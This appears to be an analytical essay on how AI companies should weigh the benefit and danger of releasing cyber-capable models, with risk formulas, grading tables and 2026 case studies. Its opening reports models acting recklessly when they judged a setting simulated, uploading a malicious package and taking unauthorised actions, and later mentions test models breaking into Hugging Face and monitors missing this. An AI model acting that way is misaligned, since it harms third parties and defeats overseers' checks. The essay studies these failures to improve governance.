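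By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The researchers later reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Believing that a situation is only a test can therefore make a model behave worse as well as better.

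Anthropic had not foreseen anything this severe from its pre-release checks. It has since built a replica of the situation. In the replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using their rate to predict real-world behaviour.

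None of these incidents involved a malicious user, so the incident formula would have put their number at zero. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. Accidents like these need a separate estimate:

extra accidents a year = tasks × chance of a severe unauthorised action × share that safeguards miss

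If a model does 10 million tasks a year, takes a dangerous action once in a million tasks, and has safeguards that miss 10 per cent of those actions, the company should expect one accident a year. Few test programmes are large enough to detect a rate of one in a million. After Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a new test, while an earlier model without production safeguards did so 48 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, but even if the trials resemble real use, 300 without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

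Safeguards can also fail together. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions will together miss only 1 per cent if their failures are unrelated, but they could still miss 10 per cent if the same trick fools both. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. However, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the setting was simulated. A second monitor relying on the same reasoning might therefore have added little.

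### The case for and against numerical limits

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed that AI companies limited what their models could do but did not seem to limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They recommended that companies set a limit on risk and use it to choose capability thresholds. Day-to-day decisions would still depend mainly on those thresholds, because capabilities were easier to measure reliably than risks.

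Later work has strengthened the case for estimating risk in numbers. Murray and colleagues point out that a company that measures only abilities cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. Righetti shows how to convert a test result into an estimate of risk. Righetti estimates that crossing the danger line would mean about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, values them at roughly $100 billion, and compares that figure with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Disagreements about such an estimate are much easier to locate than disagreements about the word "significant", because a reader who thinks the estimate is too high can change one assumption and see how the result changes.

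These estimates should be treated with caution, mainly because their ranges are so wide. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic once AI crosses that line runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. If the limit were 1 per cent, a company could pass by choosing optimistic assumptions, while a critic could use pessimistic ones to demand that it stop. The experts who supply the assumptions can also be badly out of date. Most of those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

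British regulators can use numerical limits for factories partly because industrial equipment fails often enough to leave a record. The worst AI disasters have no such record, so a company should not treat the difference between risk estimates of 0.9 and 1.1 per cent as meaningful. It can still use numbers to distinguish one expected disaster in ten years from one in 10,000 years, and words such as "low" are not much use without that distinction.

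### Grading a danger when estimates span a factor of 100

Because the estimates are so rough, each grade should cover a tenfold range. The following scale is a new construction with invented boundaries. It counts incidents that kill at least 50 people:

| Extra incidents a year | About one in | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.0001 | Over 10,000 years | Low |
| 0.0001 to under 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 years | Medium |
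| 0.001 to under 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 years | High |
| 0.01 to under 0.1 | 10 to 100 years | Very high |
| 0.1 or more | 10 years or less | Unacceptable |

Larger disasters need stricter boundaries. For an attack that would kill 5,000 people, the company should divide the boundary figures by at least 100, because otherwise the same grade would permit 100 times as many deaths. It should also add up the risks from different threats, so that six medium risks don't count as one.

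The estimators should not see the importance rating. For each term, they should write down the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their reasons. Murray and colleagues had their experts do this, discuss the differences and then estimate again. The company can then combine the answers by running a simulation thousands of times, each time drawing a value for every term and multiplying the values together.

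The result should be graded by its high end, the figure that the true danger has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The best guess can hide a small chance of much greater danger. If a release has a 90 per cent chance of causing 0.001 incidents a year and a 10 per cent chance of causing 0.1, the best guess is 0.001, but the average is 0.0109, almost 11 times higher.

The best guess for the public version of the flaw-finder was 12 extra break-ins a year. If one break-in in 2,000 would kill at least 50 patients, the expected rate is 0.006 such incidents a year, which falls in the "high" grade. If the range spans a factor of 100 with the best guess in the middle, the high end is ten times greater, at 0.06, so the company should grade the danger as "very high". Because each grade covers a factor of ten, uncertainty of this size raises the grade by one.

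This gives the company a reason to find better evidence. If a trial or a stronger test of the safeguards narrowed the range to a factor of two either way, the high end would be 0.012. That would still be graded very high, but only just, so a small improvement in the safeguards would lower the grade. Evidence can narrow disagreement in practice. For example, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the laboratory trial's results and each other's forecasts.

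Anyone who wants to stop a release could try to do so by imagining an extreme case, but combining several people's estimates limits that power, and written reasons let others challenge a far-fetched estimate. A more serious objection is that the method could delay releases that would have done more good than harm, because it uses the high end of the estimates for danger but gives little credit to forecast benefits. If that keeps happening, the company should change the published boundaries and explain why. Lowering its estimates instead would repeat the mistake of the UN officials who understated the danger to keep their programmes running.

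## Choosing a form of release

Once a company has rated how much a release matters and graded its danger, it can compare the two in a table like the UN's. The version below is a new construction. It keeps the UN's limits but measures danger in extra severe incidents a year:

| Extra severe incidents a year | Danger | Releases that may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01 | Low | Levels 1 to 4 |
| 0.01 to under 0.1 | Medium | Levels 1 to 3 |
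| 0.1 to under 1 | High | Levels 1 and 2 |
| 1 to under 10 | Very high | Level 1 only |
| 10 or more | Unacceptable | None |

A severe incident here is an attack that shuts down an essential service, such as a town's water supply, for several days. Suppose that half of these attacks cause a death. Incidents on the earlier danger scale kill at least 50 people, which makes them about 100 times as deadly, so the boundaries here are 100 times higher.

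The company should apply the table to each form of release separately, starting with the narrowest and counting only the added benefit of each wider one.

### The risk ceiling

The last row of the table is the risk ceiling. Ten severe incidents a year would cause about five deaths, and no importance rating can justify that much danger.

The ceiling could rule out a level 1 release for a danger of two or three deaths in six months, even though such a release has to prevent at least 100 deaths over the same period. But it rules out only that form of release, so if a health ministry needs the model urgently, the company can look for a narrower arrangement that gives the ministry most of the benefit with less danger. The ceiling also protects people who never agreed to the danger when a forecast of lives saved is exaggerated. A company that uses a ceiling has to accept that it will sometimes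 stop a release that would have done more good than harm.

The ceiling applies to the total danger from all the company's models, so a new release may be allowed less danger than its row in the table permits. If the other models already account for nine incidents a year, the new release must add less than one.

The closest thing to a ceiling in 2026 was Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos models to the public. In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. But the decision limited just one form of release, since about 50 partner organisations were already using Mythos Preview, and Anthropic intended to lift the limit once its safeguards improved. With a numerical ceiling, better safeguards would lower the estimate of danger but leave the limit unchanged.

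### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mozilla's figure is better evidence of benefit because those flaws were fixed.

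Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding it protected the public less than Anthropic thought. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, so the model's ability to exploit flaws may have been a better reason for caution than its ability to find them.

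A small group of outsiders also reportedly got around the restriction in April and gained access to Mythos Preview. According to a Bloomberg account relayed by Fortune (2026), they got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and they guessed where to find the model from leaked information about the company's habits. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. A company that gives only vetted users access to a model should therefore not assume that none of its users will be malicious.

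Partners were also a small share of the people who defend software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, but everyone else had to keep working with weaker tools.

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, passes queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The restricted version, Mythos 5, had some of the safeguards removed and went to approved defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

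Fable 5 let the public use most of the model's abilities, but its safeguards also blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, because a wide margin makes it harder for an attacker to reach the dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5 per cent of sessions trigger the safeguards. That figure is an average across all users, and someone who repairs software for a living would probably trigger them far more often.

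Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both versions. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

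Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost nothing to an attacker's chance of success, and the suspension took a useful tool from defenders for little gain. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but outsiders could repeat the comparison using the public models it named.

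Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work.

The two versions still exist. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted one. This is the best current example of matching the form of release to the user's work, although Anthropic does not use a permission table.

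### OpenAI's checks on users

A request for a model to find the flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. A filter that checks only the request has to allow both or block both. Checking who is asking gives the company more information for deciding whether to help.

OpenAI began doing this in February with a pilot programme, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less often when vetted users ask for help with defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. By May, approved defenders could also use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for authorised work, though OpenAI still restricted requests that could lead to real harm.

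The programme allows useful security work that a single public filter would block. However, it disadvantages defenders who find it hard to prove who they are or whom they work for, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software. It also makes approved accounts a target, because a criminal who takes one over gets its looser safeguards.

An approval is easy to reverse. If one user is dishonest, the company can close that account without affecting the others. Anthropic could not be this selective in June because it lacked the one fact about its users that the government's order depended on. A company that knows more about its users can withdraw a model from fewer of them, but it has to collect more personal information to do so.

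### Moonshot's open weights

The Chinese company Moonshot AI chose to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but first tried to make the model less useful for attacks. It offered the model through its own apps on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability grew steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to train it to break into computers. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

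To measure the effect, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and a working copy of the program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
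|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal cut the score by 9.5 points. Without it, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than the old one, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. Someone who downloads the released model still gets far more help with an attack than they would have got from K3.

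The cut moved the model from above DeepSeek's score to below it. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not using open weights to advance the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. The company also argued that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access would help defenders, such as teams checking old code that is rarely reviewed for security.

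Comparing the capabilities of open and closed models leaves out safeguards, which a company can't enforce once people have downloaded the weights. A weaker open model can therefore add more danger than a stronger closed one.

Outsiders can now test the released model, but they can't check the 90.5 per cent figure unless Moonshot also gives them the version it kept. Somebody might also restore the missing ability by training the model on security material, much of which is public. That may still be harder than undoing a trained refusal, because the model has to learn something new.

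Moonshot can't reverse its release of K3.1 Pro. It could improve the next model, but K3.1 Pro would still be on other people's computers. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the earlier K3 was well behind the leading American models, but warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

### A worked decision

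Suppose a company has a model that can find and exploit flaws in the computers that control waterworks. The country suffers ten severe attacks on its water supply each year. The company could give vetted engineers access to the model, offer it to the public with safeguards, or publish the weights. All the figures are invented, and each danger estimate is already the high end of its range.

The company estimates the danger with the incident formula, multiplying the number of malicious users, the share who attempt an attack, the added chance of success and the share of attempts that safeguards miss:

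Vetted users: 5 × 10% × 2% × 50% = 0.005

Public service: 1,000 × 10% × 2% × 10% = 0.2

Open weights: 1,000 × 10% × 2% × 100% = 2

The vetted version refuses fewer requests, so its safeguards miss half of misuse attempts. It is still by far the safest because the company expects only five malicious people to get through its vetting.

A panel then rates importance without seeing these figures. Lending the model to engineers would prevent two of the ten attacks, or 20 per cent. A public service would also help some smaller waterworks and prevent another 3 per cent. Open weights would prevent 4 per cent more than the vetted release. Because users could adapt the model to their own equipment, the panel is more confident that they would achieve this.

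| Form of release | Contribution × likelihood | Importance | Danger | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | 4 × 4 = 16 | Level 2 | 0.005, low | Go ahead |
| Public service | 2 × 4 = 8 | Level 3 | 0.2, high | Refuse |
| Open weights | 2 × 5 = 10 | Level 3 | 2, very high | Refuse |

Under the more generous cut-offs the UN once used, a score of 10 would put the open weights at level 2. They would still fail, since very high danger requires level 1.

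The public service is a closer case than the table suggests. On these figures, it would do slightly more good than harm, preventing 0.3 attacks a year and causing 0.2. But if the company had overestimated the benefit by 50%, there would be no gain, and the people attacked because of the release might not be the ones it helped. Refusing it is reasonable, though a company that cared only about the total number of attacks would disagree.

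The company can also improve the safeguards and try again. If they miss 4 per cent of attempts instead of 10, the danger falls to a level that the table permits for level 3:

1,000 × 10% × 2% × 4% = 0.08 (medium)

Before approving a release with stricter safeguards, the panel has to rate its importance again, because the safeguards may also block more of the engineers' requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did with harmless coding. If the public service would now prevent only 1.5 per cent of attacks, its contribution falls from 2 to 1 and its score to 4. That makes it a level 4 release, which may go ahead only at low danger, so the company would still have to refuse it even though the stricter safeguards had made it safer.

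### If the model is ten times more dangerous

The added chance of success is hard to estimate for a new model. Suppose the true figure is 20 per cent instead of 2, while the benefits stay the same:

| Form of release | Danger at 2% | Danger at 20% | Decision at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | 0.005, low | 0.05, medium | Go ahead |
| Public service, missing 10% of attempts | 0.2, high | 2, very high | Refuse |
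| Public service, missing 4% of attempts | 0.08, medium | 0.8, high | Refuse |
| Open weights | 2, very high | 20, unacceptable | Refuse |

The vetted release passes under both estimates, so the company can start without knowing which is right. The improved public service passes only under the lower estimate. To pass at 20 per cent, its safeguards would have to miss fewer than 0.5 per cent of attempts. Publishing the open weights is now above the ceiling, so even an urgent request from a public body could not justify it.

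It would therefore make sense to give the engineers access to the model first and spend the following months narrowing the estimate. The company could measure how much the model helps the engineers with the hardest steps of an attack on a test system, and pay outsiders to try to defeat the public version's safeguards. If the evidence supported the lower figure, the company could then open the public service.

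Theft could matter more than any of the vetted users. If someone stole the weights and published them, the danger would be the same as for open weights, originally estimated at two incidents a year. A 10 per cent yearly chance of such a theft adds 0.2 expected incidents, 40 times the danger from the five malicious users. Most of this danger exists even if the company never releases the model, so that part belongs in the total the company checks against the ceiling. But if lending the model makes theft more likely, the added danger belongs in the estimate for the release.

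### What a company can take back

Suppose the company opens the public service with safeguards that miss 10 per cent of attempts, believing the added chance of success is 2 per cent. The true figure is 20 per cent, so the service causes incidents at a rate of two a year. The company discovers this after three months and shuts the service down:

2 incidents a year × 0.25 years = 0.5 incidents

If it had published the weights, the rate would be 20 a year. It might take three years for waterworks to repair enough of their flaws to make the model useless to attackers:

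20 incidents a year × 3 years = 60 incidents

The same mistake does 120 times as much harm with open weights, because the lack of safeguards multiplies the harm by 10 and the longer time multiplies it by 12. The permission table includes only the factor of 10, because it shows danger per year and is based on the assumption that the estimate is right.

A company should therefore add two conditions before it publishes weights. It should run the same model as a service for at least six months, and the open weights should still pass if the added chance of success is ten times the estimate. Both conditions are new proposals. Moonshot's first stage lasted 12 days, which may be enough to find obvious faults but is very little time to learn how criminals would use the model.

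These conditions would delay or prevent many open releases, and users also benefit in some ways when a release can't be reversed. In June, Fable 5's users lost access overnight because of an order that most of them had no part in. A waterworks that had downloaded a model could have kept using it. People who distrust a company or its government have a good reason to want a tool that neither can switch off, so the company should count this as a benefit when it rates the open weights. It still has to consider the people whom attackers harm with such a tool.

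Closing a service doesn't fully reverse its release. Attackers still know the flaws they have already found, and a competitor may have copied some of the model's ability by training its own model on the answers. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using outputs from Fable to improve K3 in this way. If that happened, Fable, a closed model with safeguards, helped improve an open model without them. A company that relies on being able to reverse a release should watch for customers collecting answers on a large scale.

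Withholding a model has lasting effects too. The company can release it next year, but that will be too late to prevent the attacks that happened while it waited. This is another reason to prefer a narrow release to none, provided it passes.

The company should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw a model. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each way around a model's safeguards on four criteria:

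| Criterion | What makes the score high |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than with existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the result into an attack takes little effort |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily find the technique |

This proposal would be better than treating every bypass as an emergency. By Anthropic's account, the bypass Amazon found would score low for capability gain, because weaker public models could do the same things. A high score on all four criteria would justify suspending the service at once. But Anthropic and its partners sell AI models or rely on them, so they have an interest in a scale that makes most failures look minor, and government testers should apply the scale as well.

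### The case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that grades dangers by their likelihood and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that organisations used these matrices in areas as different as terrorism and highway construction, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improved decisions. He also found serious mathematical faults in them.

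The worst is that a matrix can put two dangers in the wrong order. The UN's table for security risks can do this. Suppose that each likelihood grade covers 20 percentage points, so that grade 3 runs from 40 to 60 per cent, and that each impact grade covers 20 casualties in the same way:

| | Likelihood | Impact | UN grade | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambush | 41% (grade 3) | 61 people (grade 4) | 12, high | 25 |
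| Bombing | 59% (grade 3) | 59 people (grade 3) | 9, medium | 35 |

The ambush gets the higher grade, although the bombing would hurt more people on average. PC3 work could go ahead despite the bombing, but not the ambush.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's conditions for a risk matrix to agree with the underlying numbers. These conditions imply that a cell with the highest grade must never touch a cell with the lowest. The UN's table meets this requirement because several grades separate "unacceptable" from "low". But Cox's basic condition guarantees only that every risk in the top grade is worse than every risk in the bottom one. A matrix can still place a smaller risk one grade above a larger one, and decisions often depend on the difference between neighbouring grades.

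The table for AI releases avoids this particular fault, because the company calculates the number of incidents before it assigns a grade. A release with more expected incidents of the same kind can never get a lower danger grade than one with fewer. But the table still sorts both danger and importance into broad groups, so it can make a similar mistake when it compares them:

| | Importance score | Extra incidents a year | Decision |
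|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 15, level 2 | 0.99, high | Go ahead |
| Release B | 14, level 3 | 0.11, high | Refuse |

Release B is almost as important as A and a ninth as dangerous, yet A passes and B fails. The table should therefore never be used to rank releases. A company about to approve A and refuse B should delay A or ask for better safeguards. It should not raise B's score to 15, because it would then be choosing scores to fit the decision it wanted.

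Grades can also misdirect spending on safety. Suppose a company can afford only one of two improvements. The first cuts a release's expected incidents from 0.11 to 0.09 a year, which changes its grade from high to medium. The second cuts another release's expected incidents from 0.9 to 0.2 a year, which leaves its grade at high. The second prevents 35 times as many incidents, but a manager who wants a release approved will choose the first. The company should compare expected incidents directly when deciding what to fund.

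A more serious fault, specific to this table, is that it measures benefit as a share of existing attacks but danger as a number of new ones. In the waterworks example, the improved public service would prevent 0.3 attacks a year (3 per cent of ten) and cause 0.08. In a country with only one attack a year, it would prevent 0.03 and still cause 0.08. The service would do more harm than good there, but neither grade would change, so the table would still allow it.

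Where a release would both prevent and cause the same kind of harm, the company should also compare the two amounts and refuse the release if it would cause more than it prevents. Releases that pass this test must still stay within the limits in the table. The company will still have to judge many releases by the table alone, because there is no agreed way to weigh cyberattacks against, say, new medicines.

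Despite these faults, a company should probably keep the table and print estimates of good and harm, with their ranges, next to the grades, so that anyone can see when a decision depends on a boundary between grades. Talbot (2018), who lists Cox's objections, still thinks that risk matrices help a group set priorities consistently and keep a discussion on track. He also warns that people with an agenda can use them to produce misleading ratings. If the company dropped the grades and estimated only the total good and harm, the same people could mislead with the total, perhaps more easily, because one optimistic forecast of benefit could outweigh any danger. A published table at least fixes how much danger each level of importance can justify before anyone proposes a particular release.

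### Rare catastrophes

A danger grade based on the average number of incidents can fail to reflect the risk of a very rare disaster. With safeguards that miss 4 per cent of attempts, the public service in the waterworks example would cause an average of 0.08 incidents and 0.04 deaths a year. If it also carried a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an attack that poisons a large city's water and kills 50,000 people, that would add one expected death a year, 25 times as many as all the ordinary incidents. But it would add only 0.00002 to the average number of incidents a year, so the danger grade would stay at medium.

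Counting expected deaths instead of incidents would reveal the problem but not describe it well. If a release kills one person every year, the company has evidence of the harm and can respond. The rare disaster would almost certainly not happen during a trial of six months or even ten years, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the danger is small. If the disaster did happen, withdrawing the model afterward would be too late to save the city. This undermines the case for learning through gradual release, which works best for frequent, small harms.

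The company should therefore grade disasters of different sizes separately, using the earlier danger scale with its stricter boundaries for larger disasters, and base its decision on the worst grade. For an attack that kills 50,000 people, "very high" danger would start at one attack in 100,000 years. The public service's risk is one in 50,000 years, which is in the "very high" grade, so the company has to refuse it as a level 3 release. The vetted release would need the same check, since one of its five malicious users might attempt the attack.

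Nobody can tell whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in 50,000 or one in five million, so the company should demand the same evidence for a claim that the model could cause one as for a claim that it will save lives. Whoever proposes the scenario should write down each step an attacker must complete, and testers should find out which steps the model makes easier. If the model helps with none of the steps that currently stop attackers, the scenario should not affect the grade. If it helps with most of them, the company should not publish the weights merely because its best guess of the probability is small.

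This approach treats rare harms and rare benefits differently. A tiny chance of causing a pandemic can block a release, but a tiny chance of preventing one does not earn it the top importance rating. This difference is easier to defend when the company can deliver the benefit later or through a narrower release. It is hard to defend when the release is mainly meant to prepare for a rare disaster, such as releasing a model that helps laboratories design vaccines before an outbreak. In that case the company should estimate how much the release changes the total chance of the disaster, counting both the outbreaks it might prevent and those it might help someone start.

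## Making the decision bind the company that takes it

A permission table restrains a company only if its managers have to use it. UN teams often did not use their ratings, and an AI company could do the same. The controls below are new proposals for preventing five of the UN's failures, though AI developers already use parts of some of them.

| Failure at the UN | Control | What an auditor would ask to see | What would reveal failure |
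|---|---|---|---|
| Teams did not compare ratings with danger | No release without a recorded comparison | Every launch in the server records, with its comparison | A launch with no comparison, or with one dated afterwards |
| Agencies inflated importance | Outside scorers and a cap on top ratings | First and final scores, and what users later achieved | Scores that nearly always rise after discussion |
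| Officials did not document approvals | Sign-off by a named person, with reasons | The signed record and the advice that person received | Reasons that would fit any model |
| Ratings went out of date | Expiry dates and triggers for review | Expiry dates of live services, and what happened after each incident | A live service with an expired rating |
| Officials approved work outside the process | A log of exceptions | The log, and every account with reduced safeguards | An exception missing from the log |

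### How the controls would work

Engineers should not be able to open a model to a wider group until the release system contains an importance rating, a danger grade and the decision that follows from comparing them. The company also has to define "release" broadly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. Without a rule like that, a company could assess a narrow launch and then widen it step by step without another assessment.

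An auditor should take the list of launches from the computers that run the models, because the safety team's list would leave out any launch the team never heard about. If there are 40 launches on the computers and 37 comparisons in the files, three launches went ahead without a comparison. The auditor should also check when work on each comparison began. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows methods from aviation and nuclear power, recommends managing risk before the final training run to reduce the burden later. Starting early also lets the company make the comparison before it has spent the money it will want to earn back.

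Outside scorers make it harder to inflate ratings, and a cap on level 1 releases, the top rating, would give a company's own teams a reason to help them. If the company allowed itself two such releases a year, a team that may need one would want to object when another team claimed level 1 for a routine product. The board could lift the cap in an emergency if it published its reasons. The main risk is that managers come to treat the cap as a target.

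The scores can show whether somebody put pressure on the panel. If members changed 15 scores after discussion and raised 14 of them, that would be suspicious, because so many rises would occur only about once in 2,000 times if rises and falls were equally likely. The discussion may have brought out benefits the members had missed, so the auditor should read their reasons before blaming anyone. Comparing the panel's forecasts with results is a better test. If the panel forecast that last year's releases would prevent 50 break-ins and they prevented 10, it should be scoring likelihood lower this year.

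OpenAI already has part of the sign-off. Under its framework, the chief executive or someone they name makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The company documents the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, and employees can ask for a summary. A full record should also contain the best argument against the release and the signer's answer to it. An auditor could then pick a launch from a year ago and try to reconstruct the decision from the record alone. If the signer approved a 200-page assessment ten minutes after it arrived, the signature is little evidence that they read it.

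When a rating expires, the service should close or narrow unless somebody renews the rating, so that forgetting to renew it reduces access. OpenAI's legal framework comes close to setting an expiry date, since the company decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. But it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that releases models often could nearly always say that one was coming, so an auditor should check whether the promised models arrived on time.

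Some exceptions are sensible. OpenAI reduces its models' safeguards during internal hacking tests to find out what the models can do, and some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems during such tests, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The log should show who allowed each exception, which rule it set aside, why, and when it ends. OpenAI's framework also permits leaders to make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, and the log should include every such decision. An empty log doesn't prove that there were no exceptions, since an auditor may still find customers using a version with fewer safeguards.

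### Why a company's incentives are worse than an agency's

UN agencies compete for donors' money, which gives them a reason to inflate their ratings. But they also share security staff and vehicles, and one official in each country decides how much danger to accept. An agency that inflates its rating may take a convoy seat from a colleague who is in the room and can object. An AI company, by contrast, approves its own releases, and the firms it competes with have no say in them.

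The people who would suffer from a bad release are mostly outside the company. Suppose that waiting a month would cost a company $20 million in sales and prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear $2 million through lawsuits and lost customers. Waiting would leave everyone taken together $30 million better off, but the company $18 million worse off. An aid agency deciding whether to send a convoy bears more of the risk itself, because its own staff are in the convoy. Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

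However, the readiness of researchers and senior staff to leave may restrain a developer more than a written policy does, because they are hard to replace. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety organisation Fathom, who argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some of its work in August. Its head of safety systems was among several senior people who had recently left. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Freedman expected market pressure to affect how long their safety efforts lasted and how thorough they were.

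A company can also weaken a control without changing any rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. Neither side disputes that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. Constantin worried that no single team now sees all the risks together. An auditor would only need to ask who adds up the risks from the separate groups and see that person's latest total, rather than settle what counts as disbanding a team.

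### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger to everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce it. The company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

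When the clause appeared in April 2025, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) linked it to the pressure to release models quickly and noted that OpenAI had already been accused of lowering its standards to do so. A week earlier, 12 former employees had argued in a court brief that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival does less than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 criminals each try two companies' models. The rival's safeguards miss 40 per cent of them and the careful company's miss 2 per cent. If the failures are unrelated, the share of criminals who get help from at least one model is

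1 − 0.60 × 0.98 = 41.2 per cent, or 412 people.

The careful company then relaxes its safeguards until they miss 20 per cent:

1 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 52 per cent, or 520 people.

It still misses only half as many criminals as the rival, but 108 more criminals now get help. But if the same skilled criminals get past both companies' safeguards, the total stays at 400 and relaxing the safeguards does no harm. To know whether it had met its own condition about overall risk, OpenAI would therefore have to measure the overlap between the criminals who get past its safeguards and those who get past the rival's.

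The clause would at least stop two companies that both followed it honestly from weakening each other's protections, because the less protective company could never cite the more protective one as its excuse. Both could still lower their protections to match a third company with no such rule. As a check, Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve its own version of this argument.

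A company that keeps a clause like this should record each use in the exceptions log with an expiry date. It should also have an outsider judge the rival's safeguards, since the company has an interest in finding them weak. If the rival fixes or withdraws its model, the company should restore its old standard.

### Whether internal rules held in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced the possibility that its own rules would require it to stop development. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were asking whether the company had already crossed its own highest threshold. At that level, the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. On 7 August, the company decided that its Astra model might have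 reached the threshold for cyberattacks.

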